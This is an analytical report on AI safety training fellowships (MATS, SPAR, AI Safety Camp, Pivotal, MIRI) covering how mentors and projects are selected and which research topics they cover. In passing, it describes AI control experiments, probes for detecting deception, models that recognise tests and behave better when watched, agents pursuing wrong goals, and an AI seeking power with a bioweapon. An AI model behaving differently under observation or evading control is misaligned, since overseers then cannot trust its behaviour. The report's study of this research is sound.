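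Most of the eight example projects concern an international agreement to halt or limit AI development. In one, a fellow would look for physical signals that are hard to fake, so that inspectors could tell when someone is training a model on monitored chips, even if the owner tried to disguise the training as some other demanding computation. In another, a fellow would work out how to limit the speed at which groups of chips can communicate with the outside, and how secure that limit would be. Training a very large model usually requires many chips to exchange data quickly, so the limit could stop someone from secretly combining several small groups into a large one.

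In a third project, the fellow would investigate whether today's AI chips might be secure enough for remote verification if combined with extra measures such as video surveillance. Many people believe they are too insecure, which would mean years of work on new chips before a treaty could rely on remote verification. Other projects require legal or historical research, on topics including the US president's powers to stop AI development and lessons from past arms control negotiations about building confidence between countries that distrust each other.

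For its first summer program, in 2015, MIRI looked for people with mathematical ability and taught them agent foundations. The 2026 program sought people with experience in research or policy, and many of its projects were about how governments could stop companies from building more capable systems at all. Someone who enjoyed mathematical proofs would not necessarily be good at policy work such as comparing arms control treaties.

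However, the relationship between the program and the institute had hardly changed. In both years MIRI taught newcomers about its own current agenda and hoped to hire some of them. The 2026 announcement says this more openly, describing finding full-time staff as one of the main goals. MIRI had already turned to technical governance before the fellowship began, so this is another case of a program's focus following that of the institute that runs it.

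MATS had a small part in this change. Kidd noted in 2024 that two of its alumni, Lisa Thiergart and Peter Barnett, were exploring technical governance at MIRI. Barnett had previously worked there on what Kidd called empirical agent foundations, and he later helped write the fellowship announcement. A program can therefore send people into governance without having offered them governance training.

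The fellowship eventually ran in summer 2026. MIRI's *Recommendations for people getting into technical AI* contains reading lists and research advice that the team prepared for the fellows. MIRI now suggests this material as a starting point for people who have completed AI Safety Fundamentals or a similar course and might need a few dozen more hours before they apply to a fellowship. In 2015 MIRI had to introduce newcomers to the field, but by 2026 it could leave that to other organisations. It released the material partly because it does not expect to run another fellowship soon.

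### Biosecurity and other security work

By 2026 some technical programs had expanded beyond AI governance into related areas of policy and security. *MATS Autumn 2026 Fellowship* invited applications from policy professionals, especially those with backgrounds in national security, cybersecurity, US-China relations, biosecurity or nuclear policy. Few people with these backgrounds would have had an obvious place at MATS in 2022.

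One of MATS's biosecurity streams has little to do with machine learning. MATS's *Aman Patel, Adin Richards* describes research on physical defences against engineered pathogens, such as stockpiling, distributing and improvising protective equipment, and building shelters in large numbers. The research relates to AI because an AI system might use a biological weapon in an attempt to take power. Another stream, described in *Sebastian Oehm, Askar Kleefeldt*, is mentored by two founders of a drug discovery company, and MATS lists it under biosecurity as well as policy and governance.

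Pivotal's regular fellowship, as advertised for early 2025, already included biosecurity alongside AI safety and governance. Pivotal later created a separate program for biodefense, the Frontier Biodefense Fellowship, which ran in London for nine weeks, from 3 August to 2 October 2026, and was designed for at least 20 people. Pivotal did not require experience in biology. It wanted engineers, founders and policy researchers as well as scientists, because much of the work would be getting equipment built and delivered.

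Pivotal's first argument was that few people have carried out biological attacks mainly because those who wanted to lacked the skill, and that AI is starting to provide it. As evidence, it cited an Anthropic trial in which participants planned how to acquire a biological weapon. Those who could use the model Claude Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as those who had only the internet. Pivotal thought that AI helped novices more than experts, and that novices accounted for much of the growing risk.

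The usual safeguards are meant to prevent an attack, for example by making models refuse dangerous requests or by checking orders for synthetic DNA. Pivotal supports these measures but points out that they have to work every time, because an attacker may need to succeed only once. A person with AI assistance might design a pathogen in weeks. Getting respirators to a country's essential workers would take months and installing better air filtration would take years, so this work has to begin before anyone knows that prevention has failed.

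Pivotal was fairly optimistic that these defences could work. Someone could design an enormous number of different pathogens, but there are only a few ways for them to enter the body. A good respirator protects against an airborne pathogen even if nobody has identified it. The fellowship therefore concentrated on protective equipment, cleaner air in buildings, detection methods that do not depend on knowing the pathogen in advance, and rapid development of drugs and vaccines. Pivotal expected the danger to be greatest sometime in the next three to 15 years. It described the work as a hedge alongside AI safety, and accepted that the work would be less urgent if AI helped defenders before it helped attackers.

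The program also reverses part of ERA's decision from two years earlier. ERA had dropped biosecurity to concentrate on AI because AI was advancing so quickly, while Pivotal gave the same progress as a reason to do more on biosecurity. Other organisers seem to have reached a conclusion similar to Pivotal's. *Announcing the AIxBiosecurity Research Fellowship* invited researchers to find ways to reduce extreme biological risks as both biotechnology and AI advance.

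Pivotal cited an estimate that about 160 people worldwide work full-time on biological threats to humanity's survival, perhaps fewer than 30 of them on the defences the fellowship covers. Yet it named 17 mentors, whereas for MATS in 2023 only one of seven governance researchers was interested in mentoring. This suggests that a small field can still supply mentors if its members badly want recruits. Three of the 17 (Patel, Oehm and Kleefeldt) also mentor the MATS biosecurity streams, and Pivotal listed the supply of mentors for future large cohorts among its main uncertainties.

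## Do programs that choose projects differently cover different topics?

MATS, SPAR and AI Safety Camp all took in newcomers in early 2026, but they chose research projects differently. MATS applicants chose a mentor, while SPAR applicants chose from a list of projects that mentors had already written. At AI Safety Camp, anyone with some research experience could propose a project and recruit a team. All three programs could draw on the same published agendas and AI models. If a topic takes a similar share of each program, the method of choosing projects probably doesn't explain it. A topic that is common in only one program is more likely due to that program's rules, organisers or applicants than to the field as a whole.

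How a program chooses projects also matters to applicants. In *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results*, yeedrag (2025) reports spending 22 hours on a MATS application, 13 of them on questions from particular streams. Applicants could suggest their own project at that stage or agree on one with the mentor after acceptance.

People move between the programs, so the programs are not fully independent. *Where do AI safety fellows go* counted 647 alumni of nine fellowships and found that 139 had done more than one. Thirteen people had gone directly between MATS and SPAR, and nine between MATS and the camp. Some people also change roles. Diogo Cruz and Shivam Raval each led a team at the camp in 2025, and both were SPAR mentors a year later.

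### From team ideas to project leads

AI Safety Camp's first participants, in 2018, proposed ideas and formed teams around the most popular ones. By 2021 the camp was fully virtual and lasted four months. The camp reports that the six teams that year discussed and chose their own research proposals.

Five of the six teams studied agents acting in simulated environments. One team modified video games so that an agent would skilfully pursue the wrong goal, and this work included the coin experiment that Ngo later taught in his course. Another team worked on agents that learn by trial and error where a mistake could be catastrophic. Its agent kept a range of estimates of how good each action might be and judged the action by a value in the lower half of that range, so an action with very uncertain results looked worse than its average. The agent could also ask a safe mentor what to do, and it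 asked less often as it learned. In a small grid world surrounded by cliffs, it eventually stopped asking and never fell off.

The teams were free to choose their projects, but outside researchers influenced their choices. Michael Cohen mentored the grid-world team, which was trying to make a proposal he had co-written practical. Peter Vamplew mentored a team working on how to balance conflicting objectives, and it tried to beat a method he had helped develop. A newcomer who wants to finish a project in four months has good reason to extend work whose author will answer questions.

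By 2023 each team at the camp had a research lead, who brought a proposal and recruited people to work on it. The organisers had found team applications the most time-consuming part of running the camp. Reviewers often couldn't tell whether an applicant suited a project that needed particular skills, whereas a lead usually knew whom they wanted to work with for three months. So the organisers helped leads plan their projects and let the leads interview applicants.

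An idea no longer needed several newcomers to choose it over the others, because one determined person could now bring an unusual idea and search the whole applicant pool for a few people who shared the interest. Some of the 14 teams in 2023 did work on unusual ideas. AI Safety Camp (2023) describes a team of twelve that built tools for thinking alongside language models, and another that reviewed what neuroscience knows about human values, from single neurons up to social behaviour. Jacob Pfau, who had been on the 2021 team that did the coin experiment, returned as a lead to test whether language models give consistent explanations of their own answers.

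### Three editions compared

The table sorts projects from three editions by what each team set out to produce, whatever its motive, and counts each project once. Interpretability projects examine a model's internals, and evaluations test or demonstrate its behaviour. Oversight and control projects develop ways to supervise models or limit the harm they do. "Agent design and human values" covers new ways to build or train agents and attempts to work out what people want. "Theory and threat models" covers conceptual work on agents and on how AI could go wrong. Governance projects aim to influence laws, standards or policy, and campaigns try to mobilise or persuade the public. The 2023 column includes only the first 12 of the 14 teams in the camp's report.

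| Area | 2021 | 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Evaluations | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Oversight and control | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Agent design and human values | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Theory and threat models | 0 | 4 | 3 |
| Governance | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Public campaigns | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| Other or unclassified | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Total | 6 | 12 | 27 |

Some of these projects could have been classified differently. One 2026 project studies "probes", simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity and flag anything that looks wrong. This report classifies it as interpretability, but its lead, Adrians Skapars, describes it as useful for control. There are only 27 projects, so reclassifying one changes an area's share by almost four percentage points.

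Interpretability followed a different pattern at the camp than at MATS. In 2023, a fifth of summer projects at MATS involved mechanistic interpretability, but none of the 12 camp teams in the table worked on it, and at most two of all 14 teams could have. The camp had much more interpretability in 2025, after MATS had decided to reduce it. At least six of that year's 32 camp projects examined the internals of models, according to the summaries in AI Safety Camp (2025). One team found that GPT-2 relies heavily on punctuation marks at several stages of its processing, while another model, Gemma, does not rely on them at all.

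Project counts also don't show how many people worked on each project. In 2025, the largest interpretability team had 23 members and studied how networks handle series of numbers, while a team working on pattern learning had three. Each counts as one project, although the first gave nearly eight times as many newcomers experience in its area.

No team in 2021 worked mainly on theory, but four of the 12 in 2023 did. One of these set out to improve an algorithm for "soft optimization", in which an agent pursues its goal only up to a point, in case the goal is slightly wrong. The team spent most of its time on the philosophy of agents instead, and concluded that an agent with well-calibrated beliefs about the true goal should simply maximise its expected success. But the outcome can depend heavily on the agent's initial beliefs, which its designers may get wrong.

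In 2025 Abram Demski gave weekly talks at the camp on his own research agenda and met each of his four team members individually, much as he planned to do at MATS a year later. Two of the four co-authored his paper. So the camp can work like a mentored fellowship when a senior researcher leads a project.

A 2026 project led by Jobst Heitzig belongs under agent design, but it has a lot in common with the older theoretical work. Heitzig considers it dangerous to give an agent a measure of success to maximise, as most designs do, because the measure may be wrong and because pursuing it gives a capable agent a reason to seek power. His agents would instead try, in moderation, to increase people's long-term power. They would need a good model of the world and human behaviour, but they would not need to know what anyone wants.

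### The organisers' influence on the camp

The organisers still influence the topics, even though leads propose the projects. For its 11th edition, AI Safety Camp divided the work between two coordinators. Remmelt Ellen handled "Stop/Pause AI" projects, which aim to slow or end the development of advanced AI, and Robert Kralisch handled conceptual and technical research. Kralisch had worked on agent foundations and led a conceptual team in 2023. Someone proposing a campaign or a theoretical project would therefore find an organiser who already cared about the subject.

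The organisers will host projects they do not yet consider a priority if the plan for reducing risk makes sense under plausible assumptions. They reject work that could make AI more capable. Chris Leong, who had led a project on AI systems that give wise advice, supported the camp but thought it should filter projects more strictly, because newcomers need to learn how to judge whether research will matter. Linda Linsefors, a founder of the camp, replied that a convincing account of a project's impact was already one of the main criteria. In one earlier edition, the organisers turned down a third of the proposals for restricting AI development and a fifth of the others, so they do not seem to have judged the proposals for restrictions more leniently.

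Ellen also worries about technical research projects that assume it is simple to make large AI systems safe, since companies could use the results to make a dangerous product look responsible. As an organiser, he was most excited about the chance of more Stop/Pause projects in 2026. He estimated that there had been about five in each of the previous two years, compared with roughly five times as many on other subjects.

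Seven of the 2026 projects announced in AI Safety Camp (2025) are public campaigns by the rule used above. Five of these are close to what Ellen had in mind. One recruits organisers for Stop AI, a group that uses nonviolent protest to demand a permanent ban on superintelligence. Another models routes to an international treaty to pause AI development, as a guide for PauseAI and similar movements. A third contacts artists, teachers, religious leaders and others who campaign against the harms of AI and tries to unite them. In the fourth, Ellen leads a circle of writers who criticise AI companies, and the fifth is a YouTube channel about losing control of AI. The other two concern consumer pressure on AI companies and public demand for responsible use of AI.

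Five of 27 is about the proportion Ellen gave for the earlier years, so the increase he hoped for may not have happened. But the area had become a stable part of the camp, and its coordinator helped run the whole program. Organisers have often led projects too, as both Ellen and Linsefors did in 2023.

The Stop/Pause label covers both public campaigning and work that other programs would class as governance. In 2025 it included a course on the legal weaknesses of AI systems used in high-stakes areas, with proposals for who should be liable when something goes wrong. ERA's fellows who studied liability in 2024 were in its AI governance track. Another team under the Stop/Pause label handed out flyers in San Francisco several days a week for three months.

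The camp may also differ from MATS on purpose. Its organisers acknowledge that many programs now train newcomers, and they cite the camp's openness to unconventional approaches when asking donors for support. A small program with little money has good reason to offer what MATS doesn't. If the camp is deliberately setting itself apart, its topics depend partly on what other programs already cover, and comparing it with MATS exaggerates the effect of letting leads choose projects.

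### SPAR's list of projects

Like the camp's projects, SPAR's are remote and part-time, but the people who write them tend to be more established. Tristan Williams, who led a project at the camp, thought he probably lacked the experience to lead one at SPAR. The camp gave him a chance because it judged mainly his idea. The mentors on SPAR's spring 2026 list come from universities, Google DeepMind, the UK's AI Security Institute, RAND, Apollo Research and smaller groups.

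SPAR lists 137 projects for that round and tags each with one or more topics. The list does not seem to be ordered by topic or title, so the first 53 projects are probably a fair sample. The table shows how often the main tags appear among these 53.

| Tag | Projects out of 53 |
|---|---|
| International governance | 12 (23%) |
| Alignment | 11 (21%) |
| AI security | 10 (19%) |
| AI control | 7 (13%) |
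| Mechanistic interpretability | 6 (11%) |
| Evaluations | 5 (9%) |
| Biosecurity | 5 (9%) |
| AI welfare | 4 (8%) |

The percentages for different tags can add up to more than 100% because 37 of the 53 projects have at least two tags. Nineteen projects (36%) have at least one governance or policy tag. None of the 53 has a tag for agent foundations or decision theory.

The projects cover a wide range of topics. In one security project, participants use a chip's radio signals, power use or sound to work out which parts of a model are active, and then try to guess the words it is producing. Another project is about whether AI systems should have economic rights, such as control of their own money. A project on running models with whole-number arithmetic, so that others can reproduce and verify the results, is surprisingly tagged "developmental interpretability", a term that normally refers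 to how a model's abilities form during training.

A few mentors account for much of the mix of topics. Aaron Scher and Robi Rahman, of MIRI's Technical Governance Team, offer five of the 12 projects on international governance. Anemone Franz of the American Enterprise Institute offers three of the five biosecurity projects, two of which are also tagged international governance. Without these three mentors, there would be five projects on international governance and two on biosecurity.

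Four of the five MIRI projects, including the one on limiting communication between groups of chips, closely match projects the team suggested for its own 2026 fellowship. The same mentors therefore offered the same questions in two programs with different application systems. The fifth project is about how governments could monitor chip production during an agreed halt to AI development. Its purpose is close to that of the camp's Stop/Pause projects, but newcomers at SPAR would pursue it by writing guidance for governments, while those at the camp might organise a protest.

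### Pivotal and a count across four programs

Pivotal's research fellowship is closer to MATS because applicants apply to named researchers. *Programs Directory*, an unofficial guide by vivekstills, describes it as about nine weeks in London for people with some experience, with research in both safety and governance. It is smaller than MATS; *Where do AI safety fellows go* found 67 Pivotal alumni and 218 from MATS. The two programs choose projects in much the same way but recruit different mentors, so a difference between their topics would be good evidence that mentors influence what fellows study.

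In December 2026 Pranjal Garg attempted a comparison that included both. For *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships*, Garg collected projects and mentor streams from the public lists of MATS, SPAR, Pivotal and AI Safety Camp, and labelled each with its research themes. After months of applying for AI safety research jobs, mostly without success, Garg had come to see each project as a clue to what senior researchers thought important, and wanted to know which research the field was betting on when it trained new researchers.

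A count like this has to combine entries of different sizes. A SPAR project is a single piece of work, but a MATS stream may hold several, and Nanda's had ten participants in winter 2023-24. If each entry counts once, his stream has the same weight as a camp project that never finds a team. One person also assigned all the labels, and two careful readers could easily disagree, as the camp's probes project shows. Having a second person label the same lists would measure how often that happens. And because the lists come from a single period, they can't show whether a theme is growing or which program had it first.

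### Which topics appear everywhere?

Interpretability has a similar share in the three programs with figures: 11% of the SPAR sample, 11% of the camp's 2026 projects and 15% of the posters at MATS in summer 2025. Evaluations make up 15% at SPAR, including its separate tag for behavioural evaluation, 11% at the camp and 20% at MATS. With counts this small, the differences could easily be chance. The camp's leads didn't need an established mentor in these areas, but they chose these topics about as often as SPAR's mentors did.

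One of the camp's projects suggests how a topic can spread without mentors. Konstantinos Krampis's team plans to search thousands of attribution graphs for patterns that a language model uses repeatedly. Anthropic developed and published the method, and a public website now produces the graphs, so the team needs nobody from Anthropic to supervise it. This is fairly good evidence that interpretability reached all three programs through the field's published work and tools, though shared funders and employers could have the same effect.

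Oversight and control also appears in all three programs, in 30% of MATS posters, 15% of the SPAR sample and 11% of the camp's projects. Redwood's idea of control had reached people outside the mentored fellowships. At the camp, Ihor Kendiukhov's project extends the early control experiments, in which a weaker but trusted model helps limit the harm that a stronger, untrusted one could do. It tests whether several trusted models, arranged in layers or side by side, work better as the gap in ability grows.

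The lower share at the camp may have more to do with resources than with who picks the projects. Raval's team wanted to work on control in 2025 but decided that the experiments needed too much infrastructure for a first step, so it spent about six weeks testing whether probes could detect deception and moved to a control setting later. By comparison, Larkin reports that MATS offers each participant $2,000 a week for computing in its winter 2027 cohort. The programs also attract different people. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* places SPAR, Pivotal and the camp among programs for a first research project and puts MATS in a more competitive group, although it notes that the placements are partly based on impressions.

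Public campaigns are the clearest example of a topic specific to one program. They make up a quarter of the camp's 2026 projects and none of the 53 SPAR projects. The camp has a coordinator who believes in this work and recruits for it, so a change in the field is an unlikely explanation for the difference. The evidence on governance is less clear. Governance is much more common at SPAR than at MATS, but SPAR's figure depends heavily on a few mentors, and its overlapping tags make every area look larger.

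Programs running in the same season differ in money, location and applicants as well as in how they choose projects, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of that choice. The camp's change of system avoids some of this problem, because the same program went from teams that chose projects together to leads who arrived with proposals. Between 2021 and 2023 it moved away from experiments on simulated agents and toward theory, human values and language models. That fits the idea that leads bring their personal interests. But language models also improved greatly in those two years and would have attracted some teams under either system. The greater variety of topics since then is even harder to interpret, because six teams could not have covered as many areas as 27.

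## How far did the supply of mentors decide the content?

In summer 2023, MATS turned down only about two of the people who offered to mentor. In 2026, it turned down roughly 80% of 275 mentor applicants. The topics available in 2023 depended heavily on who was willing to supervise newcomers, but by 2026 MATS could have filled its cohort with several quite different mixes of research. It is therefore easier in the later cohorts to distinguish the program's own preferences from the effects of a mentor shortage.

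### From a mentor's application to a project

Prospective MATS mentors describe their field, their experience, the projects they might supervise and the number of participants they expect to take. MATS accepts some of them and gives each a number of places. The mentors then choose participants, and each participant agrees on a project with their mentor.

The number of places each mentor gets matters as much as who the mentors are. MATS was short of money in 2023, so it gave each place to the mentor for whom it thought one more participant would do the most good. According to the *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, an experienced mentor might get four places before a less experienced one got any, but a new mentor's first participant might do more good than an experienced mentor's eighth. Mentors set their own upper limits and had reason to keep them low, because for 95% of that winter's mentors,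 time spent on another participant would have slowed their own projects.

Mentors could be as selective as they liked, and that winter their acceptance rates ranged from 2.6% to 33%. In summer 2023, one MATS mentor thought none of the applicants were good enough and took nobody. A summer 2024 applicant wrote in *My experience applying to MATS 6.0* that research experience close to the mentor's interests seemed to count much more than other experience. The applicant was also surprised that some mentors' current interests had little to do with their earlier work, so a mentor's publications are an imperfect guide to what their participants will do.

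MATS has since taken over more of the early screening. Each stream used to review its own applications, but *MATS fellow selection* records that MATS reviewed them centrally for the first time in summer 2026. For winter 2027, people applying to empirical streams take standard tests before any mentor sees their applications. Mentors then rank the applicants they want, and MATS uses the mentors' and applicants' rankings to make the final matches.

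The last step, agreeing on a project, varies by stream. In winter 2023-24, mentors most often shaped their participants' research, though some assigned topics or offered a list. The summer 2026 streams were just as varied. MATS describes a cybersecurity stream whose mentors set the project's direction and let participants decide how to carry it out. The mentor of a control stream proposes several projects but also considers participants' ideas. At ARC, the mentor and participant discuss the options and choose one that suits both ARC's research goals and the participant's preferences. Participants can influence the project under any of these arrangements, but they probably can't move it far from the mentor's field.

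### When MATS accepted nearly everyone

In February 2026, Ryan Kidd told Jacob Haimes, host of the podcast *Into AI Safety*, how he had chosen mentors for the summer 2022 cohort. He had mostly picked people whose writing had influenced him or who spent time at the Berkeley offices where he was based. When MATS then got funding for a cohort twice as large, he decided that this method was "very arbitrary" for something that could affect the direction of the whole field, and that the research a young field emphasises might have lasting effects.

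By summer 2023 MATS was seeking mentors more widely, but it ended up with 15 and almost no one in reserve. It could decide how many places each mentor got and whom to approach, as it did when it looked for governance mentors, but it could not easily replace mentors in one research area with mentors in another. The large share of projects on evaluations that summer is therefore weak evidence that MATS considered evaluations especially important.

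| Cohort | Applied to mentor | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2022 | – | 100% |
| Summer 2023 | about 17 | about 88% |
| Winter 2024-25 | 87 | 44% |
| Summer 2025 | 115 | about 48% |
| Winter 2026 | – | 27% |
| Summer 2026 | 275 | about 20% |

Some of these figures are rough. The summer 2025 figure relies on a reader's count of 55 mentors on the program's website. For summer 2026, a fifth of the 275 applications is only 55, but MATS announced 100 mentors, so some applications probably covered several people.

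### Choosing from 87 applicants

For winter 2024-25, the 87 prospective mentors asked for about 223 participants, nearly three for each of the 80 places MATS expected to fill. In a published account of how it chose among them, written mainly by Daniel Filan, MATS called the system a "chain of trust". MATS picks expert advisors, the advisors help pick mentors, the mentors pick participants, and the participants often pick specific projects. MATS staff have a say at every stage, but they do not need to be experts in every kind of research.

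To find the advisors, MATS made a list of about 100 people and invited about 30, of whom 12 were available. Most of the 12 worked in more than one area. Six worked on interpretability, six on control or red teaming, five on evaluations or demonstrations, five on governance or security, three on scalable oversight, and one on agent foundations.

MATS's advisors scored mentor applicants out of 10, said how confident they were, and recommended how many participants each should have. They concentrated on applicants in their own fields. The median applicant had four reviews, and all but one had at least three. MATS generally accepted anyone with an average of 7 or more. It also took some applicants who scored between 5 and 7, to make the research more diverse and offset possible biases in its group of advisors. In some neglected areas it gave special attention to the specialists' scores, so a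 single advisor may have had a lot of influence over agent foundations.

MATS used judgment as well as the scores. It accepted one person who expressed interest after the deadline, because that person was very prominent in the field. Some mentors took fewer participants than MATS had offered them, so it gave more places to other mentors and brought in some from a waiting list. It still ended with 77 participants, three short of its target.

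| Track | Applied to mentor | Accepted | Acceptance rate | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight and control | 18 | 11 | 61% | 24 |
| Evaluations | 14 | 8 | 57% | 17 |
| Governance and strategy | 15 | 6 | 40% | 8 |
| Agency | 15 | 6 | 40% | 10 |
| Interpretability | 24 | 7 | 29% | 18 |

Interpretability had the most applicants and the lowest acceptance rate. At the overall rate of 44%, MATS would have taken about 11 interpretability mentors instead of seven. The difference could partly be chance, but the acceptance rates fit the shift away from mechanistic interpretability that MATS had announced in the spring.

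If each track had received places in proportion to its applicants, oversight and control would have had about 16 participants instead of 24, and evaluations 12 or 13 instead of 17. Interpretability would have had about 21, and governance and agency about 13 each. By this estimate, MATS's selection moved about 12 of the 77 places, or 16%, from one track to another.

Mentor applicants to MATS wanted an average of 2.6 participants each. If that average held in every track, the interpretability applicants alone could have taken about 60 people, and the governance applicants nearly 40. MATS could therefore have chosen from a wide range of cohorts, and it chose one fairly close to the applicants' mix of research areas. The scoring system may be one reason, because a program that takes the highest-rated applicants will roughly reproduce the mix of the applicant pool unless its advisors favour some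 areas or it sets quotas.

The table also helps explain why governance remained small at MATS. Fifteen people applied to mentor in governance and strategy, and nine of them did not become mentors, so by that winter MATS was no longer simply short of volunteers. MATS has not said how many of the nine were good enough.

By summer 2026 there were 30 advisors, and MATS had more room to use its own judgment. Kidd told Haimes that MATS automatically accepted roughly the top 10% of mentor applicants and rejected the bottom 40%. About half of the mentors it accepted came from the group in between. For returning mentors in that group, MATS relied on ratings from past participants and staff. For new ones, it listed research agendas it wanted to boost, accepted mentors to cover them, and filled the remaining places on merit. Kidd thought that 20 long shots, each a small part of the program, could together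 make up a large share of it.

He still described mentorship as the main bottleneck in AI safety. But MATS seems to have had fewer places than capable mentors, since he estimated that at least 100 of the mentors it had turned away were good enough. He had passed their details to as many other programs as he could find, so the topics at those programs may depend partly on which mentors MATS turns away. This is another reason not to treat the programs as independent of one another.

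### Can outsiders check the process?

When MATS published its account, it gave the advisors' fields and types of employer but not their names. Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, objected that knowing an advisor had worked at a frontier lab or was interested in control did not help him decide whether to trust that person's judgment. He wanted MATS to be more specific or, ideally, to name the advisors, so that identifiable people would be accountable for the choices. Without that, he did not think outsiders could audit the chain of trust.

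MATS replied that it had promised not to identify advisors without their consent. It compared the system to anonymous peer review, which lets reviewers be honest without fearing reprisals and whose integrity depends on its editors. Here the editors were MATS staff and the program's main funders. Habryka answered that anonymous peer review is a recent invention without a great record, and suggested letting advisors choose whether to be public. Only a minority of the people who recommend grants at the Survival and Flourishing Fund had gone public, but he thought that even a few names helped.

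MATS later named ten of the 12 advisors, and the other two asked to remain anonymous. The ten include Neel Nanda, Ethan Perez, Lee Sharkey, Buck Shlegeris and Marius Hobbhahn, who leads Apollo Research. All five had been MATS mentors. Nanda and Sharkey had mentored the previous winter, and Kidd, in *AI Safety Fieldbuilding*, lists the other three among the mentors for summer 2024. Established mentors were therefore helping to choose new ones, which could make it harder for mentors with unfamiliar agendas to be selected. MATS ignored advisors' ratings of themselves and required them to declare conflicts of interest, but an advisor could still favour a familiar kind of research without any connection to the applicant.

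Half the advisors worked on interpretability, yet applicants in interpretability did worst, which does not fit a simple version of this worry. Perhaps the specialists were harder on their own field, or perhaps MATS held interpretability back after it had the scores. The average score in each track and the number of mentors MATS accepted with scores between 5 and 7 would help settle this, but MATS has published neither. Habryka got most of the names he wanted, but outsiders can't tell how much of the mix came from the advisors and how much from MATS.

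MATS added five advisors for summer 2025, including Ben Garfinkel of GovAI, and Jesse Clifton and Caspar Oesterheld, who both study cooperation between AI systems. This gave more weight to areas that previously had few advisors, although Clifton and Oesterheld had already mentored at MATS.

### One mentor with ten participants

Nanda's ten participants in winter 2023-24 are the clearest case of one mentor affecting the figures. If all ten count as interpretability participants, they made up about 36% of that group, and leaving them out lowers the area's share of the cohort from 44% to 34%. If MATS had given his ten places to other areas, the share would have been 29%.

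One mentor's absence would therefore have changed the percentages at least as much as the nine-point cut MATS planned for the next cohort, and someone who saw only the percentages could not have told which had caused the change.

The cohort figures also leave out most of the people Nanda taught. Thirty people took part in his training phase, and 14 more audited it, knowing they could not continue. Together, they were more than four times the number included in the count. He planned a similar process for early 2026. *Neel Nanda MATS Applications* describes a research task of 12 to 20 hours, then five weeks of paid online work for about 32 people, and then 12 weeks of research in Berkeley for about eight of them.

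People Nanda could not take could still end up in interpretability at MATS. In summer 2026 another mentor, Arthur Conmy, planned to interview those who had done Nanda's research sprint. Conmy's stream tests whether interpretability techniques are useful for safety problems, partly by comparing them with simpler methods.

By summer 2025, Nanda's participants were 9% of the people named on posters, so he had less effect on the cohort as a whole. But they made up half of the interpretability track, and as that track shrank, his research interests mattered more within it.

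### A different kind of interpretability

Those interests were already changing. According to MATS's *Neel Nanda*, Nanda grew more pessimistic from mid-2024 about "ambitious" mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer a network's computations as completely as possible. He began doing less basic science and more work on practical problems such as monitoring models for harmful behaviour.

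In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) announced that his team at Google DeepMind had spent the past year moving to a "pragmatic" approach. The team tries to solve problems that stand directly in the way of AGI going well, and chooses those where it has an advantage over other researchers. It measures progress on proxy tasks, which are smaller problems that stand in for the real goal and have clear results. Much of the work Nanda recommends is not mechanistic interpretability.

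One example in Nanda's *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025) concerns models that can tell when they are being tested. Such a model might behave well in the test and worse in ordinary use, so researchers would like to suppress its awareness of being tested. In Anthropic's work on this problem in a Claude Sonnet model, a simple form of steering, which changes the model's behaviour by adjusting its internal activity, worked better than more complex methods. This result is a good reason for someone who mainly wants a more reliable test to try the simple method first, though it would be little help to someone who wanted a full account of how the model recognises a test.

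The change affected what newcomers worked on. Nanda's training in winter 2023-24 included lectures on sparse autoencoders. In early 2025, he invited applications and suggested models that produce a long chain of thought as one of the research areas. Two of his participants presented their study of such chains that summer. His stream for winter 2027 is labeled both "interpretability" and "AI control and monitoring", and its possible projects include finding out why a model did something that looked dangerous.

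This required no decision by MATS, which kept accepting the same mentor. His participants' places stayed in the interpretability track, so a count by track would show no change. The dates suggest that the influence came directly from Nanda. His participants were studying chains of thought several months before he published his new approach, so the publication could not have prompted their choice of topic. The best alternative explanation is that models of this kind had only recently become available, and many researchers would have wanted to study them in 2025 whatever they thought about reverse-engineering networks.

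Nanda's change of mind could also have affected other streams, because he was advising MATS on mentors around the same time. If he had become more sceptical of ambitious projects, he might have scored them lower. There is no public evidence that he did, and the other advisors would have limited the effect.

### Did applicants' interests decide the mix?

Mentors might influence content less than they seem to if programs mainly offer what newcomers already want. In spring 2024 Kidd compared the research interests of 1,331 applicants with those of 54 potential mentors for the next two cohorts. Both groups favoured interpretability, so the comparison can't show which group had done more to make the area so large.

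It is more useful for explaining the decline, because MATS was already planning to cut interpretability's share. Later that year, interpretability again had more prospective mentors than any other track, and MATS accepted fewer than a third of them. A lack of interested newcomers or willing mentors therefore cannot explain the cut. The supply of mentors did help make it possible, since MATS could expand oversight and control only because 18 people had applied to mentor in that track.

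Figures for summer 2026 suggest that applicants did not lose interest in interpretability afterwards. The table uses data from MATS's *Per-stream-cluster attribute profiles*, part of the unsigned analysis of applications.

| Area | Streams | Applicants | Applicants per stream | Ranked by at least one stream in the area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 8 | 604 | 76 | 6.8% |
| Dangerous capability evaluations | 11 | 699 | 64 | 8.6% |
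| Control and oversight | 13 | 627 | 48 | 9.4% |

Interpretability was the hardest of the three areas to enter, even without counting Nanda's stream, which has a separate selection process. This suggests that newcomers hadn't lost interest in it, since that should have made it easier to enter. The comparison is imperfect because people could apply to as many streams as they liked, so an area with more streams gave them more chances to apply, and mentors in different areas may have had different standards.

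MATS also has enough applicants that it could probably have filled its summer 2026 places with several different mixes of topics. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* reports that 2,203 people applied and 126 received offers. Applicants are also fairly flexible about which stream they join. MATS's *Stream–applicant matching* found that, of the 108 people who accepted offers, 40 joined their first-choice stream and 66 joined one of their top three. Another 24 joined a stream lower on their list, and 18 joined one they had not ranked, often because they had not submitted a list.

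The supply of suitable applicants matters more when a mentor needs an unusual combination of skills. A large pool of machine learning engineers would not have helped Abram Demski much to fill his agent foundations stream. Even a popular program can fail to find the right person, as happened with the mentor who took nobody in 2023.

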